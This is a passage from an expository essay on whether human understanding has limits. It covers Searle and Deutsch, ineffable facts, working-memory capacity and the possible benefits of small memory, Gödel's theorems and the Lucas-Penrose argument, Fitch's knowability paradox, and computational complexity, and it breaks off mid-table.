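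Someone who had never heard of chess could follow a strong chess program by hand, treating it as arithmetic on lists of numbers. Given enough time, they could beat a grandmaster without knowing that they were playing a game. The philosopher John Searle made the same point in 1980 by imagining a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. Some of Searle's critics replied that the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese, but even if they do, the man himself doesn't know what he has said.

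Deutsch could reply that people can study a calculation until they see why it works, and sometimes they can. If you add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, you get 5,050 without learning much. But if you pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, you get 50 pairs that each add up to 101, and you can see why the total is 5,050. Finding the pairs takes an idea that you wouldn't get by adding more carefully. The universality of computers doesn't guarantee that people will always find such an idea, or that one exists for every calculation. Deutsch's conclusion therefore depends on a claim about human creativity that no theorem about computers establishes.

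Differences in speed can also matter more than Deutsch's argument suggests. An ordinary processor can carry out a billion steps in about a second. A person doing one step per second without sleeping would need almost 32 years, and nobody has ever lived long enough to finish four seconds of the processor's work. People could pass the work down through the generations, but then no one person would have followed the whole calculation.

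Fallible Pieces points out that people can always add more memory and speed. But if they do this with a separate computer, the person who reads the answer may understand no more than before. People who are too slow may also never solve a problem at all. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) notes that they may need to solve it to preserve the conditions in which anyone can work on problems.

### Whether language and mathematics are narrow

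Boudry and Deutsch both think language and mathematics have enormous reach, but the physicist Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, suspects that the reach of both is narrow. He accepts that tools have greatly enlarged the abilities people started with, but doubts that they have added any wholly new kind. Four-dimensional geometry is a fairly good example of enlarging an existing ability, since the fourth coordinate works just like the other three.

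Wolpert's main evidence is the form of mathematics. Every proof is a finite series of statements, each a finite string of symbols from a finite set. Even mathematicians who study infinitely long statements describe them with finite ones. Human language has the same form, and Wolpert finds it suspicious that a system people developed partly for talking around campfires should happen to be adequate for describing all of reality. If ants had a theory of the universe based on scent trails, they might also think it covered everything. A single-celled organism cannot form the idea of a question, and Wolpert wonders whether people lack some equally basic idea.

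Finite strings may not be so restrictive. A digital photograph is a finite string, and so is a digital recording of a symphony. Any creature with a finite memory may need finite messages to share what it knows. If so, a more capable but finite mind would face the same restriction. Still, Wolpert is right that people can judge the reach of their ideas only by using those ideas. Everything they can think of seems expressible, but that is weak evidence that everything is.

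Wolpert also offers a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if all n cases so far have had some feature, the probability that the next case has it too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Wolpert says that none of the other species in the history of life, which he thinks number in the billions, has had the abilities needed to understand reality fully. With a billion species, the rule gives humans only about a one-in-a-billion chance of being the exception. But the same reasoning would give humans a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to write, so it is not a reliable guide to what makes them unusual.

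### Facts that nobody could express

Hofweber asks whether there are facts that human beings cannot represent in thought or language at all, which he calls ineffable. A fact is "completely ineffable" only if people could not represent it even with unlimited time and memory. A list of the distances between every pair of sand grains on Earth would be far too long for anyone to state, but it doesn't count because each distance is easy to state. If there are completely ineffable facts, and some other mind can represent them, then Deutsch is wrong that minds can differ only in speed and memory.

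Nobody could give an example of a fact that humans can't represent, but Hofweber's arguments that such facts exist don't require one. A honeybee can represent where nectar is, but not that Greece is in an economic crisis. Hofweber thinks some facts are probably beyond us in the same way. There are also more real numbers than possible sentences in a human language, and at least one fact about each number, so there seem to be more facts than sentences. But here we lack only names for the numbers, which a more capable mind could supply.

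A name is not always enough, however. Pruss (2025), in *The unthinkable and the ineffable*, points out that if Alice is thinking about exactly one fact, other people can stipulate that "Xyzzies" is a sentence expressing it, and so express the fact without having any idea what it is. Hofweber is more concerned about missing kinds of structure. The word "because" in "The glass broke because it fell" lets the sentence connect two facts, not just attribute a property to an object. There might be other such connections that no human language can express.

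If there are many ineffable facts, it is puzzling that scientists never seem to run into one. Hofweber explains this with an analogy to whole numbers. Just as adding or multiplying whole numbers always gives another whole number, the causes and explanations of anything people can express may always be expressible too. Inquiry would then never lead people to the facts they were missing. Hofweber (2018), in *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation*, concludes that people should be humble about metaphysics but need not be about ordinary inquiry. Such a limit would give almost no protection, because building a weapon requires only knowledge of ordinary causes.

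Hofweber doubts the assumption behind all these arguments, that facts exist independently of us. If his daughter wants a unicorn, she wants something, even though there are no unicorns. So "something" does not always refer to a thing in the world, and "everything" may not either. "People can express every fact" might then just summarize a long list: people can express that snow is white, that grass is green, and so on for every sentence of their language. Everything on the list is true, so there would be no ineffable facts. In *Conceptual Idealism*, Hofweber (2017) defends the related view that human minds are central to reality. In *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations*, Filcheva (2017) also argues that if some of reality is beyond us, talk of ineffable facts is the wrong way to describe it.

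Nagel's nine-year-olds could use the same argument in their own language and conclude that they can express every fact, although relativity would still be beyond them. Hofweber denies that his argument is just a verbal trick and says there is no better way to ask the question. But he grants that aliens who could represent no more facts than we can might still find it easy to invade Earth. Knowing that the aliens have no extra facts is little comfort if we are worried about what a more capable mind could do.

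### What would count as evidence

Boudry and colleagues support their view by pointing out that people have grown used to ideas that once seemed absurd, such as a moving Earth or solid objects that are mostly empty space. They also expect progress to slow down rather than stop. Slower progress would not settle the matter, though, because it could also mean that people were running out of truths they can understand. Hofweber predicts that scientists will never encounter ineffable facts, so the fact that they don't is not evidence against his view.

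We would learn more about whether our understanding has limits if we met a more capable mind. Wolpert suggests asking other intelligent animals, extraterrestrials or our own successors, who he thinks will probably arrive within 50 to 100 years and may be artificial. Under Hofweber's "incommunicability test", a truth is beyond us in principle if a being that understands it and has mastered our language could not convey it to us however hard it tried. If the being succeeded even once, we would know that truth was not beyond us, but a failure would be harder to interpret, because the being might be a poor teacher or we might need more time.

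The pattern of failures could help distinguish these explanations. If Deutsch is right, people should keep making progress when they get more time, better notes and more patient teaching. If they lack the concepts, progress should stop at some point however much extra time they get, even if they can use the theory to make correct predictions. The test would be more convincing if the same teacher had already taught them other theories that were equally long and complicated.

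## Working memory: how small it is and whether smallness helps

Multiplying 38 by 47 in your head is hard because you have to hold one partial result while you work out the next. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. It is small, and it is the clearest example of a capacity limit. Even Deutsch accepts that minds can differ in memory and speed. How much that difference matters depends on how far people can make up for a small memory with notes and mental tricks.

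Some psychologists also argue that a small working memory is useful. If they are right, experiments could provide evidence that people benefit from a mental limit.

### Seven items or four

People who hear a list once can usually repeat about seven items. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), the psychologist George Miller asked what the limit applies to. One possibility was the amount of information, measured in bits. One bit distinguishes two equally likely options, a decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, and a word chosen from a list of 1,000 carries about 10. Seven digits therefore carry about 23 bits, and if that were the limit, people would remember only two or three such words.

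When the psychologist J. R. M. Hayes read out lists at one item a second, people recalled about five words, or 50 bits of information. They recalled about nine binary digits (zeros and ones), which carry only 9 bits. Miller concluded that the limit applies to the number of items, however much information each one carries. He called these items chunks, meaning whatever a person has learned to treat as a single unit. "Dog" is one chunk to someone who knows English but may be three separate sounds to someone who doesn't.

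Miller suspected that the number seven turned up in several kinds of experiment only by coincidence. Nelson Cowan, in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), reviewed a wide range of later evidence and put the true limit at three to five chunks. The two figures can be reconciled. Cowan suggests that people can attend to only a limited number of things at once, but that other kinds of storage can briefly keep items available without attention. Someone who hears a telephone number can also repeat it silently or group the digits in pairs, and so recall seven digits while holding fewer than seven chunks.

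### How many variables people can relate

People can repeat a list without understanding it. Understanding depends on grasping connections, so the number of variables people can relate at once is a more informative measure. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) proposed measuring capacity this way in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*.

Graeme Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain later tested the idea in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) by asking people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose a medicine raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points when taken with food but by only 5 without it. The 15-point difference is a two-way interaction between medicine and food. If that difference is 15 points for adults but only 3 for children, there is a three-way interaction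 of 12 points between medicine, food and age. If those 12 points depend on the time of day, the interaction is four-way, and explaining what the number means already takes some effort.

The researchers chose interactions because people have to consider all the variables together and cannot easily split the problem into smaller ones. Accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and people did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. The University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, reported that their confidence fell as well, so they seem to have noticed when they were struggling to understand the problem.

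The participants had graphs, so their difficulty was not simply remembering numbers. Yet anyone who can subtract could calculate the size of a five-way interaction on paper. Five variables with two values each give 32 conditions. Subtracting the results in pairs gives 16 differences, subtracting those in pairs gives 8, and so on down to a single number after 31 subtractions. Someone who did this would know whether the interaction existed and could use the data to choose the best treatment. They might still not understand how the five variables work together, whereas a mind that could relate ten variables might see it at a glance.

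### How chunking gets round the limit, and what it loses

In 1954 the psychologist Sidney Smith reported a way to remember far more binary digits than the usual nine. Miller illustrates it with this sequence of 18:

101 000 100 111 001 110

There are only eight possible groups of three binary digits, so each can be named by a digit from 0 to 7. The sequence then becomes 504716, which most people can remember. Smith taught schemes like this to 20 volunteers, who studied them for five or ten minutes. They all improved, but by less than he had expected, probably because anyone who stops to work out a translation misses the next group. He then drilled himself until he could repeat about 40 binary digits without a mistake. He still held no more than about a dozen chunks, but each now contained several digits.

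Smith's code loses nothing, because 5 always decodes to 101. Most everyday chunking is less exact. Miller thought the most common kind was putting things into words. A witness to an accident may remember their own description of it and later fill in details that fit the description. Miller thought this was why the errors in eyewitness testimony are not random.

Chunking can also hide relations between variables. A driver reads speed from a dial as a single quantity, although it is distance divided by time. This leaves the driver free to think about how speed and a wet road together affect braking. To work out what happens to speed if the distance doubles and the time halves, the driver has to consider distance and time separately again. Drivers rarely need to do this, because stopping distance depends on speed and not on how long the journey has taken.

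The variables in Halford's graphs can't be grouped so conveniently. Someone could combine medicine and food into one variable, "treatment", with four possible values. They could then say that the effect of treatment depends on age, but they could no longer see that food changes the medicine's effect more in adults than in children. Chunking works well for a complicated system whose parts affect one another through a few summary quantities, such as speed. If everything in a system depends on everything else, people may be able to calculate what it will do without ever understanding why.

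This limit could remain even if people had every concept they needed, unlike the one McGinn proposed. It is hard to show that such a limit is fundamental, because someone may always find a new summary quantity that makes the system simple to understand.

### Knowing less about colleges and cities

In *More Is Not Always Better* (2003), Ralph Hertwig and Peter Todd dispute the common assumption that cognitive limits are only a handicap. Their first example is limited knowledge. They showed groups of Americans and Germans the names of 50 highly ranked American liberal arts colleges and asked which ones they recognised. The Americans recognised 75 percent and the Germans 22 percent.

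Someone who recognises only one of two colleges can guess that it ranks higher, a rule called the recognition heuristic. When only one name was recognised, this rule would have been right 62 percent of the time for the Americans and 74 percent for the Germans. Recognition was a better guide for the Germans because a college has to be quite famous before many of them have heard of it. Hertwig and Todd calculated that, over all pairs, the Germans could have chosen correctly 58 percent of the time and the Americans 54 percent.

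Nobody in the study actually had to choose between colleges, and the calculation seems to treat the Americans unfairly. If everyone recognised the average number of names for their group, the pairs would divide roughly as follows:

| Names recognised in the pair | Americans | Germans |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 56% | 5% |
| One | 38% | 35% |
| Neither | 6% | 60% |

The published totals are roughly correct only if people guess at random whenever they recognise both names or neither. The Americans would then have to ignore whatever they know about the colleges in more than half the pairs. They would match the Germans if they chose correctly in only about 57 percent of the pairs where they recognised both names.

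In a better test, which Hertwig and Todd also describe, Daniel Goldstein and Gerd Gigerenzer asked students at the University of Chicago to choose the larger of two cities. The median score was 71 percent for American cities and 73 percent for German ones, although the students recognised only about half of the German cities. Researchers call this a less-is-more effect. Remarkably, the students did as well on cities they knew little about, but two percentage points is a small advantage. Later tests of the same idea had mixed results.

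The effect depends on how accurate the extra knowledge is. Suppose recognition gives the right answer 75 percent of the time when it applies, extra knowledge gives it 60 percent of the time, and people otherwise guess. Someone who recognises half of 100 cities will be right about 65 percent of the time, while someone who recognises them all will be right only 60 percent of the time. But if the extra knowledge is also right 75 percent of the time, the person who recognises every city does better, scoring 75 percent against 69.

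Forgetting can help in the same way, by keeping people from recognising everything. *An ecological perspective to cognitive limits* (Gaissmaier, Schooler and Mata, 2008) describes a computer model of memory that received the names of German cities as often as the *Chicago Tribune* mentioned them. When the model used the recognition heuristic, it was most accurate when it forgot at a moderate rate. But it had no direct access to the strength of its memory for each name. A mind that could count how often it had met each name could choose the more common one without forgetting anything.

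### Small samples and the detection of correlations

Yaakov Kareev found a possible benefit in the small size of working memory. Animals and people often have to judge whether two things go together, such as running away and being chased. The usual measure is correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no linear relation. Kareev argued in *Through a narrow window* that people can judge a correlation only from the few cases they can hold in mind, and that such small samples tend to exaggerate it.

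The exaggeration arises because a correlation cannot exceed 1. If the true correlation is 0.5, the correlation in a sample can be at most 0.5 too high but as much as 1.5 too low. A few large underestimates therefore balance a larger number of small overestimates, and the typical sample shows a stronger correlation than the true one.

An approximation due to the statistician Ronald Fisher gives the size of the effect. He converted a sample correlation r into

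z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

For a true correlation ρ and n observations, z follows roughly a bell curve. Its centre is the converted value of ρ plus ρ/[2(n − 1)], and its standard deviation is 1/√(n − 3). With ρ = 0.5 and n = 7, the converted value of ρ is 0.549, the centre is 0.591 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The centre is about 0.08 standard deviations above 0.549, so the sample correlation exceeds 0.5 about 53 percent of the time.

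That is barely more often than not, and small samples have a much larger drawback. If the two things are unrelated, seven observations will still produce a correlation stronger than 0.5, in one direction or the other, about a quarter of the time. Four times as many observations almost remove these false alarms:

| Observations | Sample exceeds 0.5 when the true correlation is 0.5 | Sample is beyond 0.5 in either direction when there is no correlation |
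|---|---|---|
| 7 | 53% | about 25% |
| 28 | 52% | under 1% |

Peter Juslin and Henrik Olsson criticized Kareev over false alarms. As Gaissmaier and colleagues explain it, someone who seems to have found a correlation needs to know how likely it is to be real. Suppose half the pairs of things a person observes have a correlation of 0.5 and the rest have none. An apparent correlation stronger than 0.5 is then real only about two-thirds of the time after seven observations, but about 99 percent of the time after 28.

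In *And yet the small-sample effect does hold* (2005), Kareev replied that one has to weigh the gains and losses from every outcome, and that critics had overlooked the difference between weak and strong correlations. An animal that misses a sign of danger may die, while one that runs from a harmless noise loses only a little energy. This is a good reason to act on weak evidence, but not to have a small memory, because an animal with a larger memory could do the same.

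The choice of threshold explains much of the disagreement. In *A Criterion-Specific Advantage for Small Samples in the Detection of Correlation*, Anderson and Doherty (2003) simulated samples of 5 and 10 from populations with a correlation of either 0.56 or zero. They scored each sample size by subtracting the rate of false alarms from the rate of correct detections. Samples of 5 scored higher if an observer accepted a correlation only when it was stronger than 0.8 or 0.9, but samples of 10 scored higher with thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7.

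Fisher's approximation shows why. At a threshold of 0.8, an observer with ten observations raises almost no false alarms but misses most of the real correlations, because few samples are that extreme. Results from five observations vary more, so more of the real correlations exceed the threshold. But an observer with ten observations who lowers the threshold to 0.5 does better than an observer with five can at any threshold, detecting about 62 percent of the real correlations with false alarms in about 15 percent of the other cases.

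Klaus Fiedler and Kareev developed the argument in *Does Decision Quality (Always) Increase with the Size of Information Samples?* (2004), reporting simulations and experiments in which the gain from more correct detections with small samples outweighed the loss from more false alarms. In a later exchange, they stated in *Clarifying the Advantage of Small Samples* that the advantage applies to choices rather than estimates and requires a high, constant threshold. Sorel Cahan objected that the advantage disappears if the threshold falls as the sample grows. A small sample can therefore help someone who demands the same striking evidence however much they have seen, but that person would do even better by lowering the threshold as the sample grows.

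Kareev, Iris Lieberman and Max Lev also ran an experiment in which they gave people red and green envelopes, each containing a card marked X or O, and asked them to predict the mark from the colour. People with smaller memory spans made better predictions. The result fits Kareev's theory, but Gaissmaier, Schooler and Rieskamp (2006) proposed instead, in *Simple predictions fueled by capacity limitations*, that these people had used a simpler strategy.

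Suppose that 75 percent of red envelopes contain an X, in random order. Someone who always predicts X for red will be right 75 percent of the time. Many people instead look for a pattern, although there is none, and predict X about three-quarters of the time, which makes them right in only 62.5 percent of cases (0.75² + 0.25²). Someone with a larger working memory may be able to keep looking for longer.

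The two explanations predict different results if the colours swap meanings partway through. If people with small spans relied on recent cases and saw exaggerated correlations, they should notice the change sooner. If they were repeating a simple prediction, they should adapt more slowly. In two experiments that Gaissmaier and colleagues describe, people with small spans did better before the change and worse after it, as the simple-strategy explanation predicts. In another experiment the pattern appeared only in men, so it may not hold for people in general.

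Category learning shows a similar trade-off. DeCaro, Carlson and colleagues (2009) describe experiments in which people with more working memory were quicker to learn categories defined by an explicit rule, but slower to learn categories that had no such rule and required them to integrate several features. The researchers' explanation was that people who are good at testing complicated rules keep testing them even when another approach would work better.

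### Learning a language with a limited memory

Children usually end up speaking a new language better than adults who start learning it at the same time, although adults remember more. In 1990 the psychologist Elissa Newport proposed that children do better partly because they take in less. Suppose a word has three parts and the scene it describes has three features. There are seven ways to choose one or more parts and seven ways to choose one or more features, so someone who notices everything faces 49 possible pairings of form and meaning. A child who retains one part and one feature considers only one pairing. It may be wrong, but the child can test it against other sentences and build on the pairings that survive.

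Jeffrey Elman appeared to confirm the idea in 1993 with a neural network, a computer program that learns by adjusting many numerical connections. As Hertwig and Todd describe it, he trained the network on several thousand sentences, some of them long, with many clauses. With its full memory, the network failed to learn how verbs agree with nouns across an intervening clause. He then cleared its memory after every three or four words, so that it could learn only from short, simple sentences. As he gradually lengthened its memory, it learned the whole set. Elman argued that the early limit had kept the network from settling on one of many wrong solutions.

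Douglas Rohde and David Plaut could not reproduce the advantage in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999). They trained similar networks on artificial languages and found that the networks could learn without starting small. Holding back complicated sentences often made learning worse, particularly as the languages became more like English. Elman's result therefore does not establish that a network like his needs a limited memory, let alone that a child does.

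Newport's proposal could still be right about children, because a child's mind is not much like these networks. But children differ from adult learners in many ways besides memory, including how much time they spend with the language and whether they already speak another one. Hertwig and Todd also warn against generalising from language, because languages have evolved culturally into forms that young minds can learn easily. Nature has not adapted to learners in this way, so a child's small memory may be well suited to learning grammar but not physics.

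### Whether it pays to ignore information

Hertwig and Todd's most general argument is that simple rules often predict better than complicated ones. A rule called Take the Best compares two options on the most informative clue, such as a college's reputation. If that clue favours one option, the rule selects that option and ignores the other clues. If not, it moves on to the next clue. Researchers compared Take the Best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together, on 20 sets of data ranging from school dropout rates to the fertility of fish. On the cases used to fit them, regression was right 77 percent of the time and Take the Best 75 percent. On new cases, regression fell to 68 percent and Take the Best only to 73 percent, although Take the Best used an average of 2.4 clues out of 7.7.

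Regression did worse on new cases because it had been fitted to chance details of the old ones, a mistake called overfitting. Hertwig and Todd give the example of predicting the 2000 US presidential election in other states from the result in Florida, where badly designed ballot papers affected the vote. A detailed model of Florida would include the effect of the ballot papers, which would make it less accurate elsewhere. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, conclude that a biased mind that ignores some available information can handle uncertainty better than an unbiased one that uses more elaborate methods.

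Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love offered another explanation in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018). In Bayesian statistics, a prior is what someone assumes before seeing the data, and a stronger prior gives the data less influence. They proved that Take the Best is equivalent to Bayesian inference with an infinitely strong prior, while ordinary regression has no prior. Methods between these extremes use all the information but give some of it less weight, and one of them did best in every simulation they ran. If the effort of calculating doesn't matter, it is better to discount unreliable information than to throw it away.

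People do have to worry about effort, so simple rules remain valuable to them. Hertwig and Todd even suggest, in what they call speculation, that the rules came first. Our ancestors may have done well with quick, simple strategies, and so never needed more than the modest capacity those strategies required. Their idea fits well with Pinker's suggestion that greater understanding would have wasted resources, and it would mean that the benefit came from the strategies and not from the lack of capacity.

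Remembering too much may also make it hard to think. Hertwig and Todd cite Solomon Shereshevskii, a Russian performer with an apparently limitless memory, whom the neurologist Alexander Luria studied for decades. Shereshevskii struggled with abstract ideas and tried to picture "nothing" and "infinity". His case is a reason to be cautious about enhancing memory, but he was one man with an unusual mind, and his need to visualise everything may have caused the difficulty regardless of how much he remembered.

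### Whether a useful limit is a protective one

The evidence supports a modest case for a small working memory. It can keep people from overcomplicating a simple problem, and it may help children learn a language. Neither benefit makes it a protective limit, because neither prevents a harm that comes from comprehension. The people who lost points by looking for patterns in the envelopes were not harmed by understanding, because the order was random and any pattern they thought they had found was a mistake. If Newport is right, starting with a smaller memory helps children comprehend more in the end.

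People with a larger memory could also get the main benefit by learning to recognise when a series is random and settling on the simple prediction, and they could still look for a pattern when there is one. Clever people often fail to settle on the simple prediction, and a small memory spares others the temptation to keep looking for a pattern. That helps only as long as the simple prediction stays right. In the envelope experiments, the people who gained from a small memory were slower to adapt when the colours changed meaning, so their limit was not a dependable safeguard even against their own mistakes.

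Simplifying a task can also be dangerous. According to the University of Queensland, Halford's team warned that an overloaded worker may switch to a simpler version of a task and leave out something important. They thought this most likely under time pressure or when circumstances combine in an unusual way, as they can in high-technology industries. An operator who considers three readings when the danger depends on four may make the wrong decision and cause an accident. A larger working memory, or a computer that combines the readings, could prevent this.

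## Limits that logic and computation set for every mind

A larger memory would let people relate more variables at once, and a faster brain would let them finish longer calculations, but some limits would remain however much memory or speed they had. The simplest example is Turing's result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The proof takes only a few lines.

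Suppose a program H could do this. Given the text of any program and an input, H would output either "stops" or "runs for ever", and would always be right. A programmer could then build H into another program, D. Given the text of a program, D uses H to predict what that program will do with its own text as input. D then runs for ever if the prediction is "stops", and stops if the prediction is "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H predicts, so H is not always right, and no such program can exist.

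The proof applies to computers of any speed, but it doesn't identify a program whose behaviour nobody could work out. Programmers can show that many programs stop, and a more capable mind could presumably do so for many more, but it couldn't use a single mechanical method for every program. Whether people are under the same limit depends on whether a computer could, in principle, do everything a human mind can. Deutsch thinks it could. Others have tried to prove that it couldn't, using a theorem of logic that Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

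### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, all precise enough for a machine to check any proof. It is consistent if nobody can derive both a statement and its negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives the first theorem roughly as follows: any consistent formal system that includes a certain amount of elementary arithmetic has statements that nobody can prove or disprove within it.

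Gödel coded statements and proofs as numbers, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He could then construct a statement G that amounts to "G has no proof in this system". If G had a proof, a routine calculation within the system would confirm that the proof existed, and this would prove G's negation. A consistent system can't contain proofs of both G and its negation, so in such a system G has no proof and is therefore true. Gödel's second theorem is that such a system contains no proof of its own consistency.

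The theorems concern proof within a particular system, and anyone can move to a stronger one. For this reason, the encyclopedia calls it a misunderstanding to conclude that some truths have no proof at all. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) describes how this works. The standard axioms for whole numbers cannot prove their own consistency, but a system that also covers sets of whole numbers can. A third system can prove the consistency of the second, and so on without end. Each new system proves the consistency of the one before it but cannot prove its own.

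A more capable mind would face the same endless series, but it might get further along it. Each new system needs axioms, and someone needs a reason to believe them. In the late 1980s, for example, set theorists settled an old question about which sets of real numbers have a well-defined length. To do so, they had to go beyond the usual axioms of mathematics and assume that certain enormous infinite collections exist. Many set theorists find this assumption plausible, but it remains more controversial than the usual axioms. A more capable mind might see good reasons for axioms that people could only guess at. People could then check every step of its proofs without knowing whether the conclusions were true.

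### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel asked what his theorems imply about the human mind. He concluded that either the mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or no human mind could ever solve certain problems about Diophantine equations, which are equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. For example, x² − 2y² = 1 has the solution x = 3, y = 2, while x² = 2y² has only the solution x = 0, y = 0.

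Gödel was considering an idealised human mind that has unlimited time and memory and makes no mistakes. Koellner reconstructs his reasoning as follows.

1. Suppose that a machine could produce exactly the mathematical statements that the idealised mind could prove.
2. All of those statements are true, so they are consistent, and the machine corresponds to a consistent formal system.
3. By the first theorem, some mathematical truth is missing from that system. Its negation is missing too, because the negation is false.
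4. The idealised mind can therefore neither prove nor disprove that truth.

So either no such machine is possible, or some truths are beyond the idealised mind, or both. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that people can solve every mathematical problem, but he didn't claim to have proved either. According to the encyclopedia, he thought that human reason would be fatally irrational if it asked questions it could not answer. McGinn thinks people do ask a question they can't answer when they ask how the brain produces consciousness.

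Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact". Koellner agrees "in some sense at least", because the logician William Reinhardt proved it from explicit assumptions about truth and proof. Avron (2020) disputes that there is a consensus in its favour and lists half a dozen critics, including Koellner. Much of the difficulty comes from idealising the mind. In Koellner's version, the mind knows every truth of elementary logic, and most of those truths have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. Koellner grants this idealisation for the sake of argument but is sceptical of how the whole debate is framed.

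This also makes the disjunction a poor guide to the difference between people and a more capable mind. The idealised mind is already far more capable than any person, so a problem it could not solve would be beyond anyone who merely thought faster or remembered more. A mind that knew different axioms might still solve it. In *Interview with Timothy Williamson* (2021), the interviewer summarises Williamson's argument that no mathematical truth is absolutely unprovable, which imagines a possible species unlike ours. Since a mathematical truth could not have been false, creatures whose brains made them certain of it would run no risk of error. That might count as knowledge, but they could have it without understanding why the truth holds.

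### Why most philosophers reject Lucas's and Penrose's arguments

If Gödel's first alternative were true, people could see mathematical truths that no machine could. The philosopher John Lucas claimed to prove this in *Minds, machines and Gödel* (1961). He argued that every machine corresponds to a formal system, so for any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic, there is a statement like G that the machine cannot produce as true, "but which we can see to be true". He concluded that minds are essentially different from machines. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989).

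The usual objection is that we can see that G is true only if we can see that the system is consistent, which can be extremely difficult. For example, we could add Christian Goldbach's 1742 conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, to the standard axioms of arithmetic. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample. The standard axioms are enough to prove this by checking every pair of smaller primes, so the new system is inconsistent. If the conjecture is true, all the new system's axioms are true, so it is consistent. Anyone who knew whether the system was consistent would therefore know whether Goldbach was right. Koellner makes the same point with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed.

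Lucas could reply that he means people with unlimited time. But these people would have to recognise the consistency of every consistent system. No machine can do that, so to assume that people can is to assume his conclusion that people are not machines.

Penrose also wrote that mathematicians are not using "a knowably sound algorithm". This weaker claim follows from Gödel's reasoning. If people could prove that a machine's output was always correct, they could also prove that it was consistent, which the machine could not. But Reinhardt showed that, on the assumptions Koellner sets out, the idealised mind could still be a machine, though it could not know which one. Timothy Carlson later proved that it could even know it was some machine, just as someone who buys every ticket in a raffle knows that one of them will win without knowing which. The arguments for Gödel's first alternative therefore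 need a further assumption, and Koellner cannot find one in what Lucas or the early Penrose wrote.

Seeing a truth that someone else cannot assert is also weak evidence of a better mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* lists an objection known as the Whiteley sentence: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. Everyone else can see that it is true, but that doesn't make them better at logic than Lucas.

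Penrose's new argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) requires a more elaborate theory of truth, and Koellner leaves that argument to a second paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a wide consensus that Lucas's and Penrose's arguments fail. This doesn't settle whether the human mind is a machine, but it means people cannot rely on Gödel's theorems to guarantee them any truth that a more capable machine would miss.

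### Truths that nobody can know

Gödel's theorems concern mathematical proof, but a much shorter argument applies to knowledge of any kind. Let p be the claim that Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs on his head when he crossed the Rubicon. Suppose that p is true and that nobody ever knows it.

1. p is true, and nobody ever knows p.
2. So the sentence "p, and nobody ever knows p" is true.
3. If someone knew that sentence, they would know p. But people can know only what is true, so it would also be true that nobody ever knows p, which is a contradiction.
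4. The sentence is therefore true, and nobody can know it.

In symbols, with K for "someone knows at some time that", the third line shows that K(p and not Kp) implies both Kp and not Kp. The logician Alonzo Church sent the idea to Frederic Fitch in 1945 as an anonymous referee, and Fitch published it in 1963. It attracted little attention until W. D. Hart and McGinn rediscovered it in 1976. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) explains why the argument troubles philosophers who think every truth is knowable. If they are right, the argument implies that each truth is known by someone at some time.

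Some of these philosophers respond by adopting intuitionistic logic, in which "it is not the case that nobody knows p" does not imply that somebody does. This lets them avoid the conclusion that every truth is known, but they still have to say that there are no unknown truths, which is hardly easier to accept. Most philosophers find the response unsatisfying, and they don't agree on where the proof goes wrong, if it does.

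The result applies to every mind if "nobody" covers every mind. *Concepts of Knowability* (Heylen and Morales Carbonell, 2023) notes that philosophers usually call something knowable if there is a possible state of the world in which someone knows it. That "someone" need not be human. The result would not apply only if some mind knew everything, since there would then be no unknown p.

The result is different if the sentence mentions only people. An extraterrestrial who had counted Caesar's hairs could know "p, and no human ever knows p", although no human could know it. This doesn't show that the extraterrestrial has a better mind, because a Roman barber could know a truth of the same kind about extraterrestrials if none of them ever learned how many hairs Brutus had.

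The argument also complicates Hofweber's proposal that a truth is beyond us if a being that has mastered our language could not convey it to us. Such a being could say the sentence, and we would understand every word. But if we came to know that p was true, the second half of the sentence would be false. So people can fail to know something without failing to comprehend it. A truth like this also couldn't protect anyone from the knowledge of p, because people could still find out p itself by counting.

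### How much a billionfold gain in speed is worth

Many problems have a solution that a computer could find eventually but not in any reasonable time. Computational complexity is the study of how the number of steps a task requires grows as the task gets larger. It shows that the same gain in speed can help very little or enormously, depending on the task.

Suppose a host is deciding whom to invite to a party, subject to conditions such as "if Ann and Ben both come, Carl must not". Each possible guest is a variable with two values, invited or not. Each additional person doubles the number of possible guest lists, so n people give 2ⁿ lists. A host who checks one list a second would need about 18 hours to check every list for 16 people, and a day and a half for 17.

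A mind a billion times faster, using the same method, could check all the lists for 46 people in a day. That is only 30 more, because 2³⁰ is slightly over a billion. To handle another 30 people in the same time, it would have to become a billion times faster again.

Other tasks grow much more slowly. Reading a list takes one step for each entry. Comparing every pair of entries takes n(n − 1)/2 steps, so doubling the list roughly quadruples the steps. The table shows the largest task that each mind could finish in a day.

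| Task | Steps for n items | One step a second | A billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
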